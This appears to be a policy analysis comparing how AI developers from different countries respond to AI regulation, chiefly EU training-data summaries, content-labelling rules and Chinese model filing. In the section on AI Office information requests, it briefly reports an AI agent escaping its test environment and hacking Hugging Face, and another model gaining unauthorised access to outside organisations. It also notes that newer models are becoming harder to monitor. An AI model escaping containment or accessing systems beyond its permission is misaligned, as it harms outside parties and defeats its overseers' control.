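Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell businesses that build on its model what they need to know, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish the training-data summary. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate other models. These providers must evaluate their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

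Releasing a model as open source removes only some of these duties. According to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* ("The EU's 'conditional need'"), a Chinese legal commentary by Zhang Ying (2026), a developer that publishes its model under a free licence, along with its *weights* (the numbers that determine what the model does), is exempt from the first two duties but must still provide the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Many Chinese developers release their weights, so these limits matter more to them than to most American developers.

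The Act states its duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out ways to meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for the few whose models carry systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and a company may sign only some chapters or withdraw later.

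Signing the code changes how the Commission's AI Office supervises a company. According to the European Commission, the office mainly checks whether signatories keep to the code. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the rules, for instance with a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. This difference in treatment slightly weakens the comparison between countries.

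Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU, and that a company can be fined simply for refusing an information request.

### Who signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. Eight were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER. Most of the others were European, including Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Neither Meta nor any Chinese model developer had signed.

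Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A year later Meta signed the EU's other AI code, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content. According to Zhang, about 190 organisations had signed that code by early August 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Chinese model developers were again missing, and the only Chinese-owned signatory Zhang names is the computer maker Lenovo.

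The content of the two codes explains better than a general dislike of European regulation why Meta signed one and refused the other. Marking a picture as artificial reveals little about a company, whereas the Code of Practice covers copyright and training data, which AI developers have been fighting lawsuits over in the United States. American companies' responses to the Code of Practice ranged from signing in full, to xAI signing in part, to Meta refusing, and at least Meta's choice seems to have depended on what it stood to lose.

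Whether a company signed the voluntary code is also poor evidence of its conduct. A company can sign to get lighter supervision, and one that refuses must still obey the Act. The training-data summary is a better test because it is compulsory and public.

### The year without fines

Blankvoort and colleagues looked for published summaries in January 2026. They entered phrases from the Act into search engines, used AI search tools, and checked the pages where developers distribute their models, company legal pages and technical papers. They began with six well-known providers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and found no summaries from them. They then used an index of open-source models to look for smaller developers.

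Their paper gives the total as five in one place and four in another, because only four of the documents were presented as public summaries. The fifth, a "data summary card" that Microsoft posted with its Phi-4 model, followed much of the official form but did not mention the Act. The researchers scored it anyway, because a reader looking for the summary would probably take it for one.

The 242 metrics are divided among eight parts of the summary, and each is a question about a single piece of information. The section on scraped web data has 46, for example, and the one on users' data has 14. An evaluator scores each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), giving more weight to the important ones, and a second person checks the result. The scores feed into a transparency grade, which reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct,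 and a usefulness grade, which reflects whether people can find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, Poland | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI, Israel | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face, US and France | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft, US | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

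On its card, Microsoft answered a question about data sources by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The fictional company Cedar filled in its form in much the same way.

The scores favour developers whose training data is simple. Only questions that apply to a provider count towards its score, so one that ran no web crawler answers "no" and gets full marks for the section on scraped data, as Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative did. Bria trained only on licensed material, which the form covers only briefly. A company that crawls the whole web has many more chances to lose marks, even if it is equally honest.

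*5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a December 2025 article by the think tank Open Future, criticized OpenAI, Google and Mistral for offering only brief descriptions of their training data, and attributed the delay in disclosing more to companies waiting for enforcement. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working out what the rules required. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) suspected that the companies were taking advantage of the period before they could be fined, and noted that much smaller teams had managed to fill in the EU's disclosure form.

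Some companies also had a legal reason for not yet publishing summaries, since older models have until August 2027. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard found summaries for eleven models from seven providers as of July 2026. He thought most of the absent companies were relying on the later deadline. That doesn't explain every missing summary, because Anthropic's Fable 5 came out in 2026 and had none.

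As of January, none of the large commercial developers, American or French, had published. The early publishers were a Swiss public project, a Polish volunteer project, and two companies with a commercial reason to advertise how they handle data. National habit may have helped them, but openness about data was already their selling point.

### What changed when fines became possible

OpenAI's summaries show the effect of the enforcement date. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) covers a model released in December 2025, but it is marked version 1 and dated 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission gained its powers. The summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July.

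On 7 August the AI Accountability Lab, the group at Trinity College Dublin to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, counted 39 summaries and thought at least 20 more were due. Anthropic and Mistral had published by then. By early December the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries from 28 providers, up from five in January, including Microsoft. Some of the increase reflects new models and better searching, but a jump this large around the date when fines became possible is hard to attribute to anything except the fines.

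The quality improved much less. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports typical grades of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, and accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out" of the duty. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which edition, so a publisher could not check whether its pages were in it. The form asks for the web domains that a provider crawled, but none had listed them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters for illegal content, without saying whether it did. Some summaries were hard to find. OpenAI, for example, put its own on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with each model's documentation.

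Enforcement had not changed this by the autumn. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, dated 2 September, got the same grades as the one for GPT-5.2. The earlier cost calculation predicts this. Anyone can notice a missing summary, so the chance of being caught without one rose sharply in August. But outsiders cannot see the training data, so the chance that somebody proves a vague summary inadequate hardly changed. Companies therefore had a strong reason to publish a summary but little reason to make it useful.

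The form also limits what a careful company can show. Companies report the size of their training data only in broad ranges, and the top range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Six models in Maynard's collection of eleven entries fell into that range, so a small model with 3 billion parameters appeared to have been trained on as much text as the leading commercial systems.

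The grades below come from the Lab's December list. A range means that a company has several graded summaries.

| Provider | Home country | Signed the Code of Practice | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | France | Yes | A to A+ | A+ |
| Aleph Alpha | Germany | Yes | A+ | C+ |
| Mistral | France | Yes | C | C |
| NVIDIA | United States | No | C+ to B | C+ |
| Google | United States | Yes | C+ | C |
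| xAI | United States | One chapter | C to C+ | C |
| OpenAI | United States | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | United States | No | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | United States | Yes | D to C+ | F to C |
| MiniMax | China | No | C+ | C |
| Tencent | China | No | C+ | C |
| ByteDance | China | No | C | D to D+ |
| DeepSeek | China | No | D+ | D+ |

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Tencent, have the same grades as Google. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has about the same grades as Meta and Anthropic. DeepSeek has the lowest transparency grade of the four Chinese companies, but the grade for Microsoft's Phi-4 card is lower. Signing the code made no visible difference either, since NVIDIA did not sign and did better than most of the large companies that did.

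The Lab also lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but for which it could not find one. All 46 come from companies that signed the Code of Practice, including fourteen from Google and six from Anthropic. The Lab calls the list preliminary, and it leaves out some obvious candidates, so it does not show that signatories are worse. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, three of the best-known Chinese developers, are on neither the list of published summaries nor the list of missing ones. Counting missing summaries by country would therefore give the false impression that no Chinese company owed one.

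### The AI Office starts asking questions

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. He describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

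The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, explained the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they respected copyright, including those that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions. Developers of the most advanced models had to say how they protected those models from theft by people or other AI systems, how much access they gave to outside testers, and how they monitored the models after public release. Some developers did not get these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

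The AI Office soon had two incidents from the summer to ask about. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

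It is unclear whether the Act covers these cases. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers argue that an agent that breaks out during a test is still part of a test. Hennis (2026), writing for a compliance consultancy, suggests in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI reported more than the law demanded. If so, OpenAI overcomplied, as a company weighing the consequences would be expected to do when a rule is unclear. Filing a report does the company little harm when the victim already knows about the break-in, while failing to file one might lead to a fine.

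In November the Commission contacted both companies again. According to Uuk, its questions included how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

The companies answer these questions themselves, which is the complaint in the open letter to EU leaders, whose signatories include the think tank The Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the EU to be able to check for itself the computing power and test results that companies report. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, sees a deeper problem. Developers decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and the law does not make them disclose these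 as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices so that outsiders could compare them. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which would go further towards independent evidence.

No public record shows that the Commission had fined a provider under these rules by early December 2026. The incident inquiries also provide little evidence about compliance culture, since they concern two American companies with offices in the same city.

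### Is there a national pattern?

The strongest hint of a national difference is that European developers wrote ten of the thirteen summaries on the Lab's list with a transparency grade of B+ or better. This might suggest that Europeans take the EU's rules more seriously.

The grades of the European companies further down the list suggest that the type of developer, rather than its nationality, may explain the differences. Mistral, the largest of these companies, has five graded summaries, and all five got a C for both transparency and usefulness. The Italian telecoms company Fastweb got a C for transparency. Most of the high grades belong to public projects and to small developers that advertise the openness of their data, such as Pleias, which trains on openly licensed text. These developers have less to hide from competitors and copyright holders, and the scoring favors simple data. A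 comparison with a similar American developer, such as the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, would help, but the Lab lists no summary from it.

American companies differ from each other about as much as companies in the full sample do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models, gave IBM 95 points out of 100 and put xAI in the bottom group. It attributes the spread to the companies' different priorities. Even individual companies, let alone countries, are inconsistent across duties. IBM signed the Code of Practice and led the index, yet the Lab could not find a training-data summary for any of four IBM models that seem to need one. xAI refused to sign the Code's transparency and copyright chapters but has published two training-data summaries.

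Companies also sometimes respond differently to similar duties in different places. California has required a public summary of training data since January 2026, and xAI has challenged that law in court, arguing that it violates the company's right to free speech and exposes its trade secrets. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, reports that a federal court rejected the challenge in March and that xAI is appealing. Meanwhile, xAI published its European summaries. It could not have made its American constitutional argument in Brussels, which fits Robert Kagan's view that the legal system a company faces matters more than the one it comes from. OpenAI complied with the Californian law, but Orr finds its disclosure there as vague as critics find its European ones. He blames copyright lawsuits, because specific disclosures leave a company more exposed to them.

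Safety practices show a similar pattern. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, one each from the United States (xAI), China (DeepSeek) and Europe (Mistral). Mistral came last, although it is based in the EU and has signed the whole Code of Practice. Meta, which refused to sign, rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. National habits do not change that quickly, so they are unlikely to explain these shifts. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules and its grades depend on reviewers' judgement, but it has no obvious reason to grade companies from one country more harshly than those from another.

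The absence of Chinese companies from both codes is the clearest national difference, and it has at least three explanations besides attitudes to law. Zhang stresses one of them, export controls. China is considering limits on sending its most advanced models abroad, and a developer that signed a European code and promoted its weights there might prompt China to impose those limits sooner. Running a model for European customers on servers in the EU could already require Chinese approval, both as an export of technology and as a transfer of data.

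A second explanation is that some Chinese developers have little to gain from the European market. This does not fit Alibaba well, because the German company Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. But it may help explain which developers published a summary, since ByteDance already answers to the Commission over TikTok and has a large European business to protect.

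The third is open release. A European company can download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers, so the developer may earn nothing from the use and have no European customers to reassure. The law still requires the developer to publish the summary. DeepSeek, which releases its weights, has published one. Moonshot and Z.ai also release their weights, but the Lab lists nothing from either company.

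The timing also counts against a cultural explanation. In early August the Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. Four months later it had graded summaries from four. The Chinese companies published theirs weeks or months after the large American ones, once the Commission had begun writing to companies that had published nothing. If they had been inclined to ignore foreign paperwork, an information request would probably not have changed their minds so fast. They may also have been slower to hire European lawyers.

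The data could still support a cultural explanation. Large commercial developers from one country would have to resemble each other more than they resemble foreign rivals of similar size, openness and exposure to lawsuits. Countries would also have to rank in the same order in the summaries, in incident reports and in answers to the AI Office, and that order would have to persist after the first fines. With four Chinese providers and one large European one, one company's change of policy could create or erase such a pattern.

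A provider's nationality is not always obvious. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the provider as OpenAI Ireland Ltd, with an address in Dublin. A researcher who sorted companies by the listed provider name would count OpenAI as Irish.

A better test will be possible in August 2027, when providers can no longer rely on the later deadline for older models. If Chinese export policy has also settled by then, and well-known Chinese developers with European customers still publish nothing while comparable American developers do publish, timing and export controls will no longer be enough to explain the difference.

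## How companies responded to AI rules at home

Companies from different countries share a regulator and a statute when they deal with the EU's AI Office, but at home they have neither in common. The duty to label AI-generated content allows the closest comparison. China, South Korea and the EU all introduced it within a year of each other, with much the same aim of stopping synthetic pictures, voices and text from passing as real.

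### One duty, three texts

| | China | South Korea | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 September 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Who must act | AI services, app stores, platforms and users | Companies offering AI products | Providers; also organisations that publish deepfakes |
| Visible label | Where content might confuse the public | On realistic deepfakes; other output may carry a hidden mark if the user is told | On deepfakes and some text on public affairs |
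| Hidden mark | Metadata in every file | Optional | On all output, and detectable |
| Technical detail | Compulsory national standard | Government guidelines | Voluntary code |
| Grace period | None after the start date | At least a year without fines | To 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Penalty | Removal of the service; penalties under other laws | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

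Chinese companies had some warning because the regulator released the final rules in March 2025 (Inside Privacy, *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*, 2025). The accompanying standard is very exact, requiring, for example, that the lettering of a visible label on a picture be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shorter side. The hidden label holds the provider's name or code and a number for the item (Qian, *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, 2026). A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months and leave the hidden label in place.

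The EU requires a mark to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible, but does not prescribe a technique. Open-source systems are not exempt, as *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) points out.

A Chinese service that writes the correct metadata into a file has complied even if a screenshot later removes it, whereas a European regulator could ask whether the mark was robust enough. A company in Seoul can meet most of its duty by telling users that they are dealing with AI. According to *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025), China only encourages hidden marks in text, while Qian describes them as compulsory for all content. The disagreement may matter little in practice, because the Chinese label sits in a file's metadata, and a chatbot's answer has no file once somebody copies and pastes it.

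Any ranking of countries by the share of services that "label" would mostly rank these texts.

### How many labels reach the viewer

Before Europe required machine-readable marks, *Adoption of Watermarking* examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate marks in about 38%. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute (2025) found a text watermark from Google but none from Anthropic or OpenAI.

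Social media platforms had promised to detect such marks and show a label. In October 2025 the news site Indicator tested this by posting 516 AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third, according to *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*. Google and Meta regularly missed pictures that their own tools had made. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new items. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67%, and YouTube managed about half. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

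These rates combine the performance of several companies. Suppose a generator marks 90% of its pictures, 80% of the marks survive editing and uploading, and the platform shows a label for 70% of the marks that arrive. Viewers then see a label on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of the pictures, which makes the platform look worse than its own 70% rate. The EU's duty covers marking by the generator but not labeling by the platform, while China's covers all three stages.

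In August 2026 the EU and California both began to require companies that make AI generators to offer the public a tool for detecting AI-generated content, as Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* explains. Ten days later Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the detectors. The rules had prompted some companies to act quickly, but few had produced a detector that worked.

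Anthropic announced that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark all its text, with no way for users to turn this off. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the method, which Google had published and used since 2024. When several words could come next, a secret key makes some of them more likely to be chosen, and anyone with the key can later count how often the favoured words appear. Users protested that watermarking would spoil the output, especially code, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

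Nemecek and colleagues tested the published version of the watermark on two open models. In prose, the watermark changed quality no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed did. In code, correctness fell by three percentage points on one model and did not measurably fall on the other, but the detector did little better than chance because code leaves the model few words to choose between. A company that watermarks code therefore does the work for almost no result, an example of means–ends decoupling. Nemecek and colleagues could not test the deployed systems because neither company has released matching outputs with and without the watermark. Outsiders also cannot check whether a provider gives each customer a different key, which would let the provider trace a text to its source. The researchers fear that watermarking could become an empty compliance ritual.

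### Labels in China

Large Chinese companies acted at once. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) lists DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), SenseTime and the platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu among those that had introduced labels or detection tools by early September 2025.

Qian looked at what companies did over the next ten months. ByteDance responded differently in three of its services. Its short-video service Dramart complies plainly, pointing users who want a copy without the visible label to an option that explains the legal conditions. Its image generator Dreamina uses the exemption to sell unmarked pictures to subscribers, while free users' pictures carry a watermark. Its overseas video service Seedance 2.0, which Chinese rules do not cover, leaves the visible watermark off by default. Because all three services belong to a company with one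 home culture, the rules and the customers explain these differences better than national culture does.

Platforms also responded differently. Rednote (the English name for Xiaohongshu) dealt with more than a million cases of AI misconduct between January and April 2026, over 800,000 of them automated accounts. Qian thinks this went well beyond what the state asked, and attributes it to the threat that fake users pose to a site built on personal contact. But unlabelled AI videos were still easy to find on Rednote and WeChat in June, and software wrongly flagged human work so often that some artists began to livestream themselves drawing. Qian found the unlabelled videos by browsing, which doesn't show what share of AI videos lack labels. To compare labelling rates in China and the US, someone would have to post known AI pictures on Chinese platforms, as Indicator did on American ones.

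A Beijing Daily reporter found clearer box-ticking in July 2026, when new rules for AI companions took effect. The reporter opened dozens of characters on several companion apps, and each had its notice, but in small grey-white letters that were hard to see against the character's portrait. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen had shut down their custom characters that same evening, and their users were already moving to specialist apps. One of these, Xingye, belongs to MiniMax, which earned 35% of its revenue from companion apps in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax therefore could not give up the feature as cheaply as ByteDance and Alibaba could.

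The Chinese state does punish missing labels. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, closed a batch of investigations into platforms in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*. In April it began a wider campaign against abuses of AI, and in July it reported action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products for faults including poor labelling and failure to file. Huawei responded by adding a check of filing and labels to its app store. Qian suggests that the regulator tolerates some failure and uses campaigns to stop it from growing. If so, companies learn what compliance means as much from the last campaign as from the text of the rules.

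Companies in South Korea face no such campaigns during the law's one-year grace period. In a survey by the Startup Alliance, an industry group, shortly before the law began, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they were not ready for it. Start-ups without lawyers would probably have given similar answers in Berlin, and the grace period meant Korean firms had little to lose by waiting.

### What Chinese developers show the state

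Labelling is a small part of what China requires of AI companies. A company must file a chatbot or image generator with the regulator before offering it to the public, and officials test the model first. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reconstructs the procedure from official documents and 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it.

Companies that offer generative AI to the public make two filings. The older one comes first, covers algorithms in general and is largely a formality. The second includes a safety self-assessment, the rules given to the people who labelled training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Companies also create accounts so that the provincial cyberspace office can try the model. If the answers do not satisfy the officials, the company retrains the model and tries again, sometimes for several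 rounds. Scholars disagree about whether this is registration or licensing. Lawyers told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, but may have to keep repeating the process for a long time.

The technical guidelines of 2024 set numerical standards for the self-assessment. A company needed at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers to a random sample of 1,000 had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The guidelines therefore guard against overcompliance as well as neglect, since a model that refused everything would fail.

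By August 2024 companies had completed 190 filings. The Cyberspace Administration's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026, plus 955 applications that run on someone else's filed model and need only a lighter local registration. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) notes that the regulator may take down unfiled services and that app stores check for a filing before listing a service, so companies have a strong reason to file. The totals are good evidence that they do, but weak evidence about safety. The regulator publishes only successful filings, and provincial offices differ in rigour, according to Qian. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed also expected the tests to focus on content, above all politically unacceptable answers, so a model could pass and still help someone write a computer virus.

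### What they show the public

The public sees far less. In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis published a review of 857 models that nine Chinese developers had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to 31 of them, and for nine of these the result was available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the results.

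The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a release. If a developer publishes one model in eight sizes and tests only the largest, its rate is one in eight, even though the sizes may behave alike. The count also begins in 2021, before chatbots were widely used and before developers anywhere commonly published safety results. It includes no American companies, so it cannot show how far behind Chinese companies are.

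Chinese companies that publish no safety results may still have tested their models. A company that needs the cyberspace office's approval to launch has good reason to test for that office and little to gain from showing the results to anyone else. State bodies also disclose little. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a research institute attached to the industry ministry, tested 15 models from three companies in 2025 and found serious risks, but anonymised most of the results. Chen's (2026) *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* reports that in July 2026 Chinese authorities also began to build a benchmark for risks such as data leaks and false answers. Counting publications therefore measures which audience a company writes for. It is fair to criticise Chinese practice because outsiders cannot correct tests they never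 see, but the lack of publications does not show that the tests were never run.

The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index has a similar weakness. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and seven experts used it to assign grades, each choosing their own weights. The scores below run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Home country | Score | Answered the institute's survey |
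|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States and UK | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts evidence they would otherwise lack, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so the index rewards openness towards foreigners in two ways. Three Chinese companies are also too few to represent the country.

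The experts looked beyond what companies published in one respect. They judged that the scores of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than company initiative, and they called leaving the most extreme risks to the government "complete passivity". This is the closest the index comes to a finding about compliance culture. Doing only what officials test for is a recognisable habit, but companies elsewhere may have the same habit and do less because their officials test for less.

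The habit may also be weakening. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, lists several changes in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page safety report on its Hy4 model, including tests by outsiders, and DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced its newest model's hacking ability, and Alibaba kept its strongest model closed. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that in early December DeepSeek also published a policy for managing systemic risk, with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. DeepSeek had lost points in the summer index for having no such document.

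### Japan's law without fines

Japan's AI Promotion Act gives companies a duty to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases of harm, advise companies and share what they learn, but cannot fine anyone. A Japanese company that ignores official guidance risks its standing with the ministry, its customers and its bank. The law relies on this risk, which may deter companies as a fine would.

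Japan's AI law requires so few specific acts that nobody can calculate a compliance rate. The evidence consists of individual cases, and the best known involve foreign companies. In October 2025 the government asked OpenAI to stop its video generator Sora 2 from copying anime characters, but OpenAI had promised rights holders more control shortly before. In January 2026 the government asked X to prevent its Grok chatbot from making sexualised pictures of real people. X restricted the feature that month, but British, European and Californian authorities were also pressing it. Neither case shows whether Japanese guidance works on its own.

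Voluntary reporting is a better sign of domestic habits. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of rich democracies agreed on a code of conduct for advanced AI, and the OECD later invited companies to report how they follow it. When the OECD published the first of these self-reports in April 2025, Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and Rakuten were strongly represented, although no law required them to report. This fits a culture in which companies do what their government evidently wants, but it also fits market interest, since these companies sell to the government and the scheme was a Japanese diplomatic project.

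### Two American laws

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias each year, and to post a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it picks 40 of every 100 women and 50 of every 100 men, the *impact ratio* for women is 40/50, or 0.8. The law does not forbid using a tool with a poor ratio.

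In 2024 researchers led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 posted audits, under 5%. Many of the other employers may have broken no law, because the city's rules cover only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer without a posted audit is breaking the law or is not covered by it, which the researchers called *null compliance*. An employer with a bad ratio also has a reason to decide that its tool doesn't qualify, because anyone suing it for discrimination could use the audit as evidence.

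The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had waited for complaints and received two in two years. Most test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. When it checked 32 companies, it found one possible breach, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 among the same companies. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, call the difference between what a law requires companies to disclose and what anyone verifies an *enforcement gap*. New York also illustrates their *specification gap*, in which the required disclosure cannot achieve the law's aim, because a job applicant who finds no audit learns nothing.

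California's SB 53 produced the opposite result on paper. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and makes it illegal for them to break it. By the summer of 2026, all five American developers in the AI Safety Index had published or updated one. The law covers few companies, a missing framework is obvious, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties. Response rates under these two laws were roughly 5% for American employers and 100% for American AI developers. The laws' drafting and the visibility of noncompliance explain this difference, and national culture cannot, because both groups are American.

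The frameworks are uneven, and the Future of Life Institute found that they sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if a model came close to a danger limit, in some cases by making the promise depend on what competitors do. The stated reason is competition, but a law that penalises a company for breaking its own promises also gives lawyers a motive to remove the firm ones, because a vague framework is hard to breach.

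The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a campaign group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, which it believed this one could not, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Because OpenAI had written the rule it was accused of breaking, the dispute was about what it had meant.

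### Habits that the rules do not explain

Legal culture may have influenced how these laws were written, as it may have with privacy law in Germany, but a foreign company operating in the same country would face the same laws.

Users show little sign of differing by country. Sellers on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, offer to strip AI watermarks, and Qian also found free tools that do this. After Anthropic's announcement, a program advertised as removing the company's watermark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, though nobody had shown that it worked.

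Chinese developers' deference to the state is the strongest remaining candidate for a habit that companies carry with them. The timing of their autumn disclosures fits this explanation. In September 2026 Beijing's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a policy document, explicitly added loss of human control to the official list of risks, and within three months DeepSeek had commissioned a test for that risk. But that September the European Commission was also waiting for answers to its first information requests, and foreign customers were asking harder questions about safety. To separate these influences, researchers would need a risk that foreign regulators and customers care about and Beijing has not mentioned. If Chinese developers with large foreign sales test for it and publish the results, they are responding to the market. If they all wait for Beijing, including those with the most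 to gain abroad, they are deferring to the state out of habit.

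## Case histories of older international standards

AI rules are too new to show what governments do once they find box-ticking on a large scale. Banking, money laundering and aviation have had international standards for decades, and in all three the bodies in charge found that many countries had adopted the rules without doing what they require. These bodies examine governments, which supervise companies, so box-ticking can start at either level.

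### Banks with healthy ratios

In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from rich countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. After the 1997 East Asian financial crisis, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank pressed the region's governments to adopt this and other Western financial standards, and most promised to.

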